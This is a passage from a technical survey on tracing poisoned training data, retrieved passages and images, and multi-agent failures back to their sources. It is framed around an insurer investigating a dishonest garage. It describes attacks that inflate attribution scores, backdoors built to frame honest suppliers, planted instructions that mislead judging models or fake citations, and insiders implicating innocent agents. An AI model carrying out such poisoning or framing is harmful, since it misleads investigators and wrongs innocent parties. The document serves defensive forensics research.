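Most of the evidence about tracing poison comes from small classifiers. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and belong to ten classes, so they are much simpler than photographs with written descriptions. None of these tests traced poisoned image-text pairs through a vision-language model to their suppliers.

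Larger models would also require much more storage. FLForensics used 15 gigabytes to save updates from 100 participants at 150 points in training. At four bytes per parameter, saving the same number of updates for a model with two billion parameters would take about 120 terabytes.

### Manipulating the scores

Suppliers may try to influence attribution scores, especially if money depends on them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a payment scheme that rewards the suppliers of the most influential training examples. In one attack, a supplier repeatedly queried the existing model and made small changes to its own data to make it harder for the model to classify. Unusual examples tend to receive high influence scores, and the supplier's share of the payments rose to between 185% and 643% of its original level. The attack required no access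 to the model's internals or the other suppliers' data.

This test measured credit, but the same scores could be used to assign blame. Someone might make an innocent garage's photographs look more influential by altering them before they reach the insurer. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes an attack that raises the scores of chosen training examples, which could in principle belong to someone else.

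In federated learning, one participant can also change the contribution scores of others. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a participant added a few synthetic examples from classes that were rare in its own data and adjusted them so that its updates resembled the shared model's recent updates in direction and size. The participant's score rose and the scores of most honest participants fell, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Checks for unusual updates did not detect the attack.

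Rose and colleagues designed a backdoor that makes honest suppliers look guilty. The trigger changes each correct answer into a particular wrong one, so the attack works only if the model can still recognise the original object. If an investigator makes the model forget an honest supplier's data, the model can become less accurate on ordinary inputs. The attack can then fail too, which makes it look as though the honest supplier caused it.

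They combined this backdoor with false labels and tested it with one malicious supplier among ten. The forgetting-based method gave the malicious supplier an average reciprocal rank of 0.315, where 1 means always ranked first. A random ordering would give 0.293, so the method did little better than chance. UTrace ranked the malicious supplier first every time. Its designers warn that other attacks might evade it by changing the model's earlier layers in ways that do not align with the harmful output.

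An accuser can also choose or invent the error that starts the investigation. Rose and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments to prevent anyone from changing a reported input or output afterwards. Gao, Quan and colleagues recommend that a person review each report before tracing begins.

Better estimates can prevent some manipulation. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a class of poisoning attacks that fools standard influence functions but not their rescaled version. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) instead calculates a range for each influence score that is guaranteed to hold for any change to the data up to a chosen size, measured by how far the data would have to move. If garage A's range were 0.02 to 0.06 and garage B's were 0.05 to 0.12, the ranges would overlap, so the insurer could not be sure that B had more influence. The insurer would also have to justify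 the size it chose, because a larger manipulation could move the scores outside these ranges.

If the scores narrow the 40 garages down to a few, the insurer can test an accusation more directly. With four suspects, it could train 16 models to cover every combination of their data, which would include cases in which two garages supplied the same poison. The insurer should also train models after removing equal numbers of randomly chosen photographs, as Li, Xiao and colleagues did when testing TraceGuard, to check that the error did not disappear only because the model had less data. It would need to repeat the runs because training is partly random, and it could still miss a guilty garage that the scores left off the list.

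## Tracing an answer to the retrieved passage or image

When the poison is in a retrieval collection instead of a training set, an investigator has far fewer items to consider. If the approval agent read five past cases before paying a claim, a good log lists all five, and the investigator can remove one from the prompt and ask the agent again. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a text system retrieving five passages took about 1.3 seconds per answer. At that speed, testing five cases one by one would take about seven seconds. The investigator should repeat each test, though, because a model's answers can vary.

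The investigator also has to decide whether to fill the removed case's place in the prompt. Keeping only the other four cases tests whether the removed one affected this decision. Running the search again, so that the sixth-ranked case takes its place, tests whether deleting the case from the collection would stop the error from recurring. The two tests can give different results. In the attack by Ju and colleagues, removing the irrelevant images from the prompt gives the agent no new evidence, so its answer may stay wrong. Deleting them from the collection and searching again brings back the useful evidence they displaced.

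### RAGForensics and the attacks it misses

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, a tool for text collections. An investigation starts when a user reports a wrong answer, and then has four steps:

1. The system's own search retrieves the *K* texts most similar to the user's question. *K* is normally five.
2. A language model reads each text beside the question and the wrong answer. It judges whether the text tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
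3. RAGForensics removes the texts that the model flagged and searches again, so lower-ranked texts move up.
4. The search stops when the model has judged *K* texts harmless.

If five planted texts fill the first search results and the model makes no mistakes, it reads ten texts in all and can skip the rest of the collection, which held millions of texts in the tests.

Across three datasets and three attacks, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. Its precision was also high because about half of the texts it judged were poisoned. Each question had five planted texts, and the search stopped after five harmless ones.

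In all three attacks, each planted text had two parts. One resembled the question, so that the search would find the text, and the other led the model to a particular wrong answer. The user's report contained that answer, so the judging model could look for it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried to fool the judging model by adding either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts.

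RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues, largely the same team, tested it on four of these attacks, and it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on two datasets. Across five datasets, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after everything it had flagged was removed. The researchers attribute this to instructions in the planted texts that misled the judging model. RAGForensics also missed all of Ahad and colleagues' false company policies.

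People also report wrong answers that nobody planted, which makes tracing harder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that there was no attack. But the answer would also remain if the tool had missed a planted text. And if a legitimate but outdated document had caused the error, removing it would correct the answer and make the document look poisoned.

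### Scoring texts instead of asking a judge

The newer tool from Zhang, Xin and colleagues, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the texts to the system in batches of five. It stops when half of the batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first batch reproduces it and the second does not, ten texts remain under investigation. Each text *u* then receives a score:

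*RS*(*u*) = [*ES*(*u*) + *SC*(*u*) + *GC*(*u*)] / 3.

*ES* is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question. *SC* measures how well a separate language model can predict the question from the text, and *GC* measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them, and divides the texts into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, which it treats as poisoned.

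In the main tests on two datasets, RAGOrigin found nearly all of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones, including for the four attacks that defeated RAGForensics. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. However, dividing texts into two groups always produces a high-scoring group, even when none are poisoned, so the operator would need separate evidence of an attack before acting on the result.

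### Finding the responsible words

A retrieved document may be genuine except for one planted sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which looks for the characters within a document that are responsible for the answer. On the first pass, the system answers normally and saves the retrieved texts, the exact prompt, the answer and the position of each text in the prompt, with no extra model runs.

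The second pass begins when someone or something flags the answer. RAGCharacter finds the highest-ranked text that contains the wrong answer, masks the matching words and runs the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, the search can end after one extra run. Otherwise it masks larger pieces and works inwards:

| Stage | What RAGCharacter masks | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | One retrieved text at a time | 5 |
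| Sentences | One sentence at a time in the most influential text | 5 |
| Phrases | Shorter pieces, preferably in the two best sentences | 12 |
| Characters | Successively smaller parts of the best piece | 6 steps |

The method keeps the chosen piece masked. If the wrong answer persists, it starts another round, up to three in total. These limits allow about 30 extra runs per round and 90 over three rounds, or slightly more if each of the last steps tests both halves of a piece.

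Cui and Liu tested five attacks, two of them versions of the same method, on six models. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 when the selected characters match the planted poison exactly. The average score over the models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the other. At most 13% of the selected characters were not part of the poison on the first dataset, and at most 23% on the second.

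These scores are weaker evidence about masking and replay than they appear to be, because Cui and Liu calculated them from the text that RAGCharacter selects by matching words to the wrong answer. RAGCharacter reports the text it finds by masking separately. The matching rule suits attacks that state the false answer openly, and Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favour such attacks.

The tests also included only answers that matched a planted falsehood. For five of the six models, between 25% and 48% of answers on the harder dataset were wrong but matched none of the planted answers. The sixth, gpt-5-mini, usually declined to answer. An attacker who causes confusion instead of a specific error could therefore leave RAGCharacter with nothing to trace.

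### Comparing context-attribution methods

Other researchers take a more general approach and measure how much each part of a prompt contributed to an answer. The simplest of these context-attribution methods removes one passage at a time and records how far the probability of the answer falls. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results, which gives each passage a weight. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of passages and gradually narrows them down.

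*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, numbers inside a model that govern how much each earlier word influences the processing of a later one. It averages the five highest weights in each passage, because a few words carry most of the useful signal. It repeats this on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages. Sampling helps because two passages that support the same answer divide the model's attention between them. With 50 passages, a sample that includes one of the two leaves out the other 61% of the time.

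They compared the methods on three datasets, with five planted passages among 50 retrieved ones. Each method had to name five suspects.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Suspects that were planted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | Answers only | 61–74% | 1 |
| Removing one passage at a time | Answer probabilities | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Using one passage at a time | Answer probabilities | 74–87% | 2 |
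| ContextCite | Answer probabilities | 74–83% | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | Answer probabilities, or answers alone with a text-similarity score | 78–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 89–96% | 6–9 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate and much faster than TracLLM, which came from an overlapping team. The time comparison is less fair to ContextCite, which ran with 500 altered prompts instead of its default 64. The method of using one passage at a time, which takes little compute, also benefited from the test's design, because each planted passage could usually cause the wrong answer alone. Asking the model for citations is unreliable because an attacker can plant an instruction to cite something else. On three sets of long documents with planted instructions, at most 25% of the passages the model cited contained those instructions.

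Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal its attention weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues used the open model Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, the newest. On one dataset, with three planted passages per question, they found 93% to 100% of the planted passages this way. The method is useful for choosing what to examine, but an accused supplier could object that the weights show how Llama processed the passage, not how the insurer's model did. The insurer could respond by removing the passage and running its own model again.

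Flagging a fixed number of passages is another weakness. If three passages were planted, a method that always flags five will wrongly flag at least two. If each of the five came from a different garage, the insurer would need further tests before accusing anyone.

### Two photographs that are each enough

Removing one passage at a time did so badly in that comparison because the planted passages were substitutes for one another. Removal tests on agent memory and training data have the same problem. Suppose a dishonest garage gets two photographs, A and B, into the insurer's past cases. Each shows a similar claim that the insurer supposedly paid without an inspection, and either is enough to make the approval agent pay.

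| Planted photographs in the prompt | Decision |
|---|---|
| A and B | Pay |
| B only | Pay |
| A only | Pay |
| Neither | Refuse |

Let *v* be 1 when the agent pays and 0 when it refuses. The score for photograph A is the change when the investigator removes it from the full set:

*v*(all) − *v*(all without A) = 1 − 1 = 0.

B also scores zero, even though removing both photographs restores the correct decision.

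The Shapley value averages the effect of adding an item to the prompt over every possible order of adding the items. It is ½ for each photograph because only the first of the two to be added changes the decision, and each comes first in half of the orders.

An attack might need two photographs, one containing a false statement and the other an instruction to trust that statement.

| Test | Score for each if either is enough | Score for each if both are needed |
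|---|---|---|
| Remove one photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Use one photograph alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value identifies both photographs in both cases, but its scores do not distinguish one case from the other. The difference could matter in a dispute, because in the first case either photograph alone could have caused the payment. An investigator should therefore keep the results of the individual runs as well as the final scores.

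### What it costs to test groups

An investigator could test all 32 combinations of five items, but 50 items have about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to test. Removing each pair in turn would identify A and B, but this would fail if the garage had planted a third photograph that was enough to produce the answer on its own. If it had planted five such photographs among 50 items, the investigator would have to find the one set that contained them all among 2,118,760 possible sets of five.

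TracLLM reduces this work by testing items in groups. Suppose the agent has read eight items, including A and B, and the investigator is looking for two suspects. The method splits the items into four pairs, with A and B in different pairs, and calculates a Shapley value for each pair. The pairs containing A and B score ½ and the others score zero. The method then splits the two highest-scoring pairs into four single items, scores each one, and keeps the top two, A and B.

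Four groups give 16 combinations, so each round takes at most 16 runs. Each round halves the groups, so the number of rounds grows slowly.

| Items | Runs to remove each item | Runs to remove every pair | Most runs to find two by halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 32 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 144 |

Searching for more suspect passages takes more computation. Finding five can require ten groups of text, which have 1,024 possible combinations, so TracLLM samples random orders of the groups instead of trying every combination. Longer prompts also make each run slower. On documents averaging 10,000 to 18,000 words, TracLLM took about six to eleven minutes per answer.

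Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the method finds every responsible item in two idealised cases: when any one of the items is enough to cause the answer, and when all of them are needed. The proof assumes that the investigator looks for at least as many items as are responsible. If the garage had planted three photographs, each sufficient on its own, and the investigator looked for two, the method would miss one. Running the agent again without the two it found would reveal the problem, because the agent would still pay.

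The other tools deal with substitutes in different ways. RAGForensics checks each text separately, so a second copy does not hide the first, but it might miss two texts that are harmful only in combination. RAGCharacter keeps earlier pieces masked while it looks for more, but it stops after three rounds by default. If five passages were each sufficient to produce the answer, it could stop before finding them all.

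### What carries over to images

Whole photographs can be removed or tested in groups in the same way as passages. It is harder to find what in a photograph caused the error. RAGForensics, RAGOrigin, RAGCharacter, TracLLM and AttnTrace have all been tested on text, and Wang, Geng and colleagues leave multi-modal models to future work. Liang and colleagues did not test any method of tracing an answer back to the photographs edited in their Vis-Poison attack.

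Text-based tracing could easily miss an edited photograph. If a garage edits a photograph of a door with two dents to show six, and the caption mentions only a dented door, a model that judges the caption would find no support for the answer "six dents". RAGCharacter's matching rule would also fail, because the caption doesn't contain those words.

A vision model could judge the photograph itself. Liang and colleagues used one in making their attack, to check whether each edited image supported the false answer. RAGForensics runs a similar check on text. An investigator who knows the wrong answer could run the same check on each retrieved photograph. But the model would also flag a genuine photograph of six dents, because the check doesn't test whether an image has been altered.

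The duplicate problem also arises within a single image, when an investigator masks part of a photograph. Suppose the insurer pays for a new door when there are at least four dents, and the photograph shows two real dents and four false ones. Covering one false dent leaves five, so the decision stays the same. Covering any three dents changes the decision, even if two of the three are real. The mask itself may also affect the answer, for example if the model treats a grey rectangle as hidden damage or refuses to judge an incomplete picture.

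Covering areas of the same size elsewhere in the photograph would help separate these effects. If a mask over an undamaged part of the door also changed the decision, the investigator could not attribute the change to the dents. Even a clear result would show only which part of the image affected the agent's decision, and the garage could still maintain that the damage was real.

Replacing the edited photograph with the original is a better test than removing it, because it changes only the edit. The six models that Liang and colleagues tested answered 83.6% of questions correctly with the original image, but only 49.3% with no image. An agent may therefore still answer incorrectly without the poisoned photograph because it lacks evidence. An investigator who doesn't have the original should check whether removing the photograph stops the agent from giving the attacker's answer, even if the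 new answer is also wrong.

If the insurer can't obtain the original, removal can still show that the photograph changed the decision, but not that the garage edited it.

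## Dividing responsibility among agents

The agent that accepts poisoned data is often different from the agent whose decision causes the loss. In the Northside case, the approval agent made the July payment, but the false line in the photographed quote had passed through the vision agent and the notes agent six months earlier.

An agent originates an error if it misreads correct information or presents an unverified claim as fact. It relays an error if it passes on what it received without changing the meaning. It fails to stop an error if it has a duty to check and does not. In this example, the vision agent relayed the claim. The notes agent left out that the claim came from a claimant, so it originated part of the error. The approval agent failed to stop the error if the insurer's policy required a second inspection.

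*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a failure with no attacker. One step correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing only where the information came from would lead back to the correct result. *BLADE* therefore checks whether each agent used its source faithfully. Across four sets of failures, these checks located the faulty step 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points more often than dependency information alone.

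### The Who&When benchmark and its successors

Researchers usually test such methods on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs. A method has to name one agent and one step. The right answer is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best scores in the original study were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Du and Chen (2026) cite these scores in *Audita* as a reason to try a different approach.

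Newer failure-attribution methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces an error from its source, through the steps that carry it, to the visible failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest step accuracy on the 126 logs from automatically generated systems; the other 58 come from a hand-crafted system.

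| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 63.8% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The three methods used different language models, so the table does not show which method is best. On the hand-crafted logs, their step scores correspond to 17, 18 and 19 correct answers out of 58.

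A method can name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a GPT-4o judge that found the right agent in 59.8% of hand-crafted logs but the right step in only 6.9%. An investigator who relied on this judge would often identify the right agent but examine the wrong action.

Experts disagree about some of these failures too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that, before discussing their answers, experts labelling another benchmark had an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Attribution was up to 76.5% more accurate with full records than with records that lacked the agents' inputs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead provides 289 expert-labelled cases in which more than one attribution can be valid.

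*Who&When Pro* is a much larger successor, with 12,326 failed runs involving text, images and video. Its developers replayed a successful run up to a chosen step, introduced an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew which step had caused each failure.

However, the inserted errors can be easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined the two text systems in the benchmark that record agents' reasoning. A simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps by reading each step's reasoning on its own. In one system, the recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on that system's answers scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. A high score on this benchmark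 may therefore reflect how its developers made the errors.

The same audit covered the Aegis benchmark (unrelated to the tool-call gate), in which a method has to name every faulty agent. With partial credit, blaming all the agents scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exactly right answers counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Many failures are impossible to diagnose from text alone. *Fine-MFA* (2026) covers 270 failed runs by agents that operate screens or act in simulated physical environments. In 145 of them, an investigator needs the images to establish at least one essential fact.

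These benchmarks provide limited evidence about poisoning. *Who&When Pro* introduces an error by adding an instruction to one agent's prompt, and the right answer is the agent that received it. In a real attack, the investigator would also want to know who wrote the instruction. In the Northside case, the Who&When rule could similarly select the vision agent, because the insurer would not have paid if that agent's report had left out the false line. The claimant is not among the possible answers. Poisoned memory may also not have been a possible answer for the method that blamed the model in all 64 of Ahad and colleagues' cases.

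### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen designed Audita for groups of software agents, robots and human supervisors. Several participants can share responsibility for a harm, or none may be responsible. An audit has five steps:

1. Each participant signs its messages as it works. A message lists the earlier messages that it acts on and the effect it is meant to have. A recorder seals the messages in Merkle trees.
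2. After a harm, the auditor checks the signatures, the links between messages and the seals. Only messages that pass every check count as evidence. The auditor lists missing and suspect messages separately.
3. The auditor discards messages whose effects never contributed to the harm. For example, if a supervisor cancelled a dangerous command before a robot acted on it, that command did not cause the accident.
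4. The auditor grades the remaining messages by asking which changes would have prevented the harm.
5. The auditor reruns the events with each proposed cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin.

The links between messages matter because two logs can contain the same words but describe different events. Suppose two planners propose the same unsafe route and a dispatcher approves it. Both planners contributed if the dispatcher's message links to both proposals, but if it links to only one, the other planner's proposal had no effect.

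The verdict for each participant covers what the participant had to do (duty), whether it failed to do so (breach), whether that failure contributed to the outcome (causation), and how serious the outcome was (harm). Du and Chen take this structure from negligence law. They intend the verdict to inform human and legal judgment, not to replace it.

### Degrees of responsibility

The degree of responsibility for a proposed cause is

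1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|).

*X* is a set of messages that an investigator must change together to prevent the harm, because changing only some of them would not be enough. *W* is a set of other messages that the investigator holds at their actual values during the test. The vertical bars mean the number of messages in the set. If a participant's messages appear in several such sets, its degree is the highest that any of them gives.

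Suppose the approval agent pays Northside without an inspection if it receives either a note from the notes agent or a past case from the retrieval agent, and in July it receives both.

| Messages removed | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | Pay |
| The note | Pay |
| The past case | Pay |
| The note and the past case | Refuse |

The investigator has to remove both messages, so *X* contains two messages and *W* is empty. The notes agent and the retrieval agent each have a degree of 1 / (2 + 0) = ½. The approval agent's payment order has a degree of 1, because removing it alone prevents the loss.

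*W* matters when removing one cause would trigger a backup. Suppose the retrieval agent supplies the past case only if there is no note. If the investigator removes the note, the agent supplies the case and the insurer still pays. If the investigator also prevents the agent from supplying the case, as it did not in the real event, the insurer doesn't pay. *X* now contains the note, *W* contains the retrieval agent's lack of output, and the note's degree is again ½. *W* was empty in all the scenarios that Du and Chen tested.

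In the first example, the three degrees add up to 2. They need not add up to 1 because each measures how much the harm depended on one participant, not that participant's share of a fixed total. The insurer therefore could not use them directly to divide a €2,400 loss.

If two photographs were planted, each has a degree of responsibility of ½ if either was enough to cause the payment, and 1 if both were needed. Shapley values don't distinguish between these cases.

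### Results for language models and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and ran three sets of 480 cases.

The score is the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones, so lower is better. A language-model judge that named a single culprit scored 0.589. Removing one step at a time scored 0.408, and Shapley values scored 0.223. Audita scored 0.170 with access to the correct answers to the problems and 0.159 without it.

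The comparison favours Audita because the true degrees of responsibility follow the same theory and list of duties that Audita uses. A solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 138 of 145 harmful incidents, which a judge that can name only one agent cannot describe correctly. That count depends partly on the duties chosen, because an aggregator with a duty that would have prevented a solver's error becomes a joint cause whenever the error gets through. Audita's advantage also depended on the model. With the smallest model, Shapley values scored 0.041 and Audita 0.111.

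The second test used CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents that Du and Chen based mainly on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita recovered the true degrees exactly in five kinds of accident, with 300 cases each. The average error was 0.303 to 0.343 for language-model judges, depending on the format, and 0.452 for Shapley values. In a mixed set of 1,002 incidents, 579 caused harm, and Audita was exact in all of them.

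The most useful result for an accused party is that Audita named no culprit in 300 accidents that nobody had caused. The language-model judges named someone every time, even though they could answer "none".

The perfect scores mainly confirm that Audita applies its own definitions correctly. A separate program calculated the true degrees of responsibility, but it used the same theory and could rerun the simulated world exactly. The accident records contained no case in which either of two failures would have been enough to cause the accident, and only one in which an error passed along a chain of participants, so they provide little evidence about how often poisoned data would produce these patterns.

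Audita had no clear advantage on the Who&When logs, which contain no signatures and can't be rerun. A reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. It identified the right step in 32.1% of cases, within the judges' range of 25.5% to 33.7%.

### Hosted models, shared memory and signing keys

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can replay events exactly, agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key.

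Exact replay requires fixed models, software and random seeds. Du and Chen ran one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together can slightly change the calculations. An insurer that rents a model from a provider usually cannot control these conditions, and the provider may have withdrawn the January version by July.

For hosted models, Audita compares repeated runs with and without the suspected cause. If there are *n* runs of each kind, it reports the cause only if the observed rate of harm falls by at least

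*δ* + 2 × √(ln(4/*α*) / 2*n*).

Here *δ* is the set margin and *α* is the accepted chance of a false report. With *α* = 0.05, the rate must fall by about 30 percentage points more than the margin if there are 100 runs of each kind, and by about 9 points more if there are 1,000. If the approval agent always paid when the note was present and paid 75% of the time when it was absent, 100 runs of each kind would be too few for Audita to report the note as a cause.

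Du and Chen experimented only with open models that they ran themselves, so their results are weak evidence about hosted models. A single successful rerun would not establish what caused a failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset on which 6.9% of failed runs succeeded when researchers reran them without a targeted repair. It also points out that a change can prevent a failure without correcting its earliest cause.

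Shared memory can violate the second assumption. If the notes agent writes to a database and the approval agent later reads it, neither has sent the other a message. The insurer would have to record each write and read as a signed message. The approval agent's decision would also have to list every note in its prompt, because the agent may be unable to identify which notes affected the decision.

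Du and Chen tested what happens when some influence goes unrecorded. When 31% of coordination was unrecorded, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, but Audita did not assign too much responsibility to any agent in 1,200 simulated cases. Poisoned training data is also outside the record. If all the agents used the same backdoored model, they could make related errors without exchanging messages.

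The third assumption is about who controls the keys. If the insurer runs every agent, some of its staff may have access to all the keys and could sign false messages in any agent's name. Garages would have more reason to trust the signatures if each agent's supplier kept that agent's key. Poisoning does not require a stolen key, because an agent misled by a false document signs its harmful messages with its own key.

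### How an insider can implicate an innocent agent

An insider with a valid key can make an innocent agent part of the cause without forging anything. In one attack, the insider performs a harmful action only if the innocent agent has sent an ordinary message, so the harm would not have happened without that message. In another attack, the insider removes a different cause that would have caused the harm anyway, so the outcome depends on the innocent agent. In both cases, an exact replay correctly identifies the innocent agent as a cause.

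Du and Chen's Audita finds a participant culpable only if it contributed to the harm and its own signed conduct broke a duty. It judges that conduct against what the participant received, so another participant's accusation does not count as evidence. In 600 simulated attacks, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility always rose to 1, but Audita never found it culpable. It also identified the insider by testing which participant's change in behaviour had made the innocent agent decisive. Du and Chen designed these attacks from their own theory, so other attacks might work differently.

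Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that follows its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer causes harm, because an agent can follow every duty and still make an honest mistake. If a vision agent follows its instructions but misreads an altered photograph, the verdict may be that it caused the loss without being culpable.

The choice of duties can also decide the verdict. In one experiment, Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causes, and the culpability findings changed in 69.8% of cases. An insurer that wrote the duties after a loss could choose ones that cleared its own agents. The insurer should therefore register the duties before any loss and publish them with the verdict.

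Requiring agents to check each other's work also creates more joint causes. Du and Chen found that 58.7% of the Who&When logs include an agent, such as a verifier or coordinator, that stayed silent during the decisive error but was not the agent labelled as responsible for it. They identified these agents by role, so the figure does not show that each one had enough information to notice the error.

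### Faithful relays and outside suppliers

If removing any one of the three agents' messages would have prevented the July payment, each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. The insurer could distinguish the agents by their duties, as in this hypothetical verdict.

| Participant | Duty | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Vision agent | Report what the image shows | Cause, no breach, faithful relay |
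| Notes agent | Record who made each claim | Cause, breach |
| Approval agent | Require a second inspection above €1,000 | Cause, breach |
| Claimant | None on the insurer's list | No verdict |

Audita tests whether an agent faithfully relayed its input by giving it a clean version. If the vision agent receives the same quote without the false line and leaves the line out of its report, it added nothing of its own. Audita would still report the agent's degree of 1, but would flag the agent as a conduit.

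The clean-input test gives a less clear result when an image has small pixel changes. In the attack by Bouzidi and colleagues, a person would see a healthy meal, but the vision model describes a high-calorie one. The model would probably describe the original image correctly, so the test could classify it as a relay. Yet the false statement first appeared in the model's own description, which failed to meet any requirement to report what a person would see.

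The insurer could also give the vision agent a duty to check photographs for tampering. A duty to detect every edit would be unreasonable, because the forgery detector in Liang and colleagues' tests missed almost all the altered images. The insurer could instead require the agent to reject photographs without a valid camera signature. An auditor could check from the record whether the agent had done this, but the requirement would also exclude many honest claimants.

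A finding against the notes agent mainly identifies what to repair if the insurer built and runs all three agents, but it could affect who pays for the loss if separate companies supplied them. In either case, the finding would not settle whether the claimant acted dishonestly.

By default, Audita's verdict may not cover the claimant, because Audita assigns degrees of responsibility only to participants in the record. When an outside event causes an accident, its correct answer is that no participant is responsible. If every agent had faithfully relayed the poisoned photograph and met its duties, the insurer would have a complete verdict that held no one responsible.

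The insurer could bring suppliers into the record by requiring them to sign their uploads. A replay without the photograph could then show that the claimant's upload was a cause. The insurer could easily check whether each upload was signed, but it would struggle to prove a breach of a duty to submit only genuine photographs, because the signed record of a false photograph can look the same as that of a real one. Zhao points out that even a settled verdict about whether an action met a policy does not establish intent or legal responsibility. To show that the claimant invented Northside's approval, the insurer would need evidence from outside the agent system, such as Northside's copy of the original quote.

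## Two designs that join detection, response and audit

The detectors, logs and tracing methods covered so far each handle part of an investigation. To use them together, the insurer would have to connect them, so that an alarm about a message leads to a quarantine and then to a record that Northside's lawyer can check. Two designs from late 2025 attempt this for agents that handle images as well as text. The design in *A Secure Accountability Framework for Multi-Modal Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2025) sends every message through one central server. The design in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Almutairi and Abdel Moaty, 2025) instead places checks around each model and records a level of trust for each piece of text or image.

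### Kumar's central server

The server stands between the agents and handles their messages in six steps:

1. Each agent registers a key with the server.
2. An agent signs each message and sends it through the server.
3. The server checks the signature and a fingerprint of the sender's state, which consists of the model's version, a checksum of its parameters and a hash of its data.
4. A detector looks for unusual messages.
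5. If it finds one, the server raises an alert and starts a quarantine and an automatic remedy.
6. The server records the event in a Merkle-tree ledger, which makes later changes detectable.

After an incident, a forensics unit produces a report that links the poisoned data to "source nodes".

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. A network trained on ordinary messages usually reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly. Kumar's detector checks how often an agent sends messages, how random their content is and how far their embeddings diverge. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 standard deviations.

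Kumar built a prototype with five agents, for vision, language, reasoning, planning and decisions. The simulated attacks were a "clean-label shift", a "targeted trigger" and a "sequential injection". Kumar names these attacks but does not describe them, so it is unclear what the attacker changed or what counted as a success.

| Design | Detection rate | Attribution accuracy | False-positive rate | Added delay |
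|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar's server | 98.5% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Federated averaging with robust aggregation | 87.6% | 52.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Blockchain log only | 74.2% | 91.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% |
| Local Outlier Factor | 63.1% | 40.3% | 10.8% | 2.0% |

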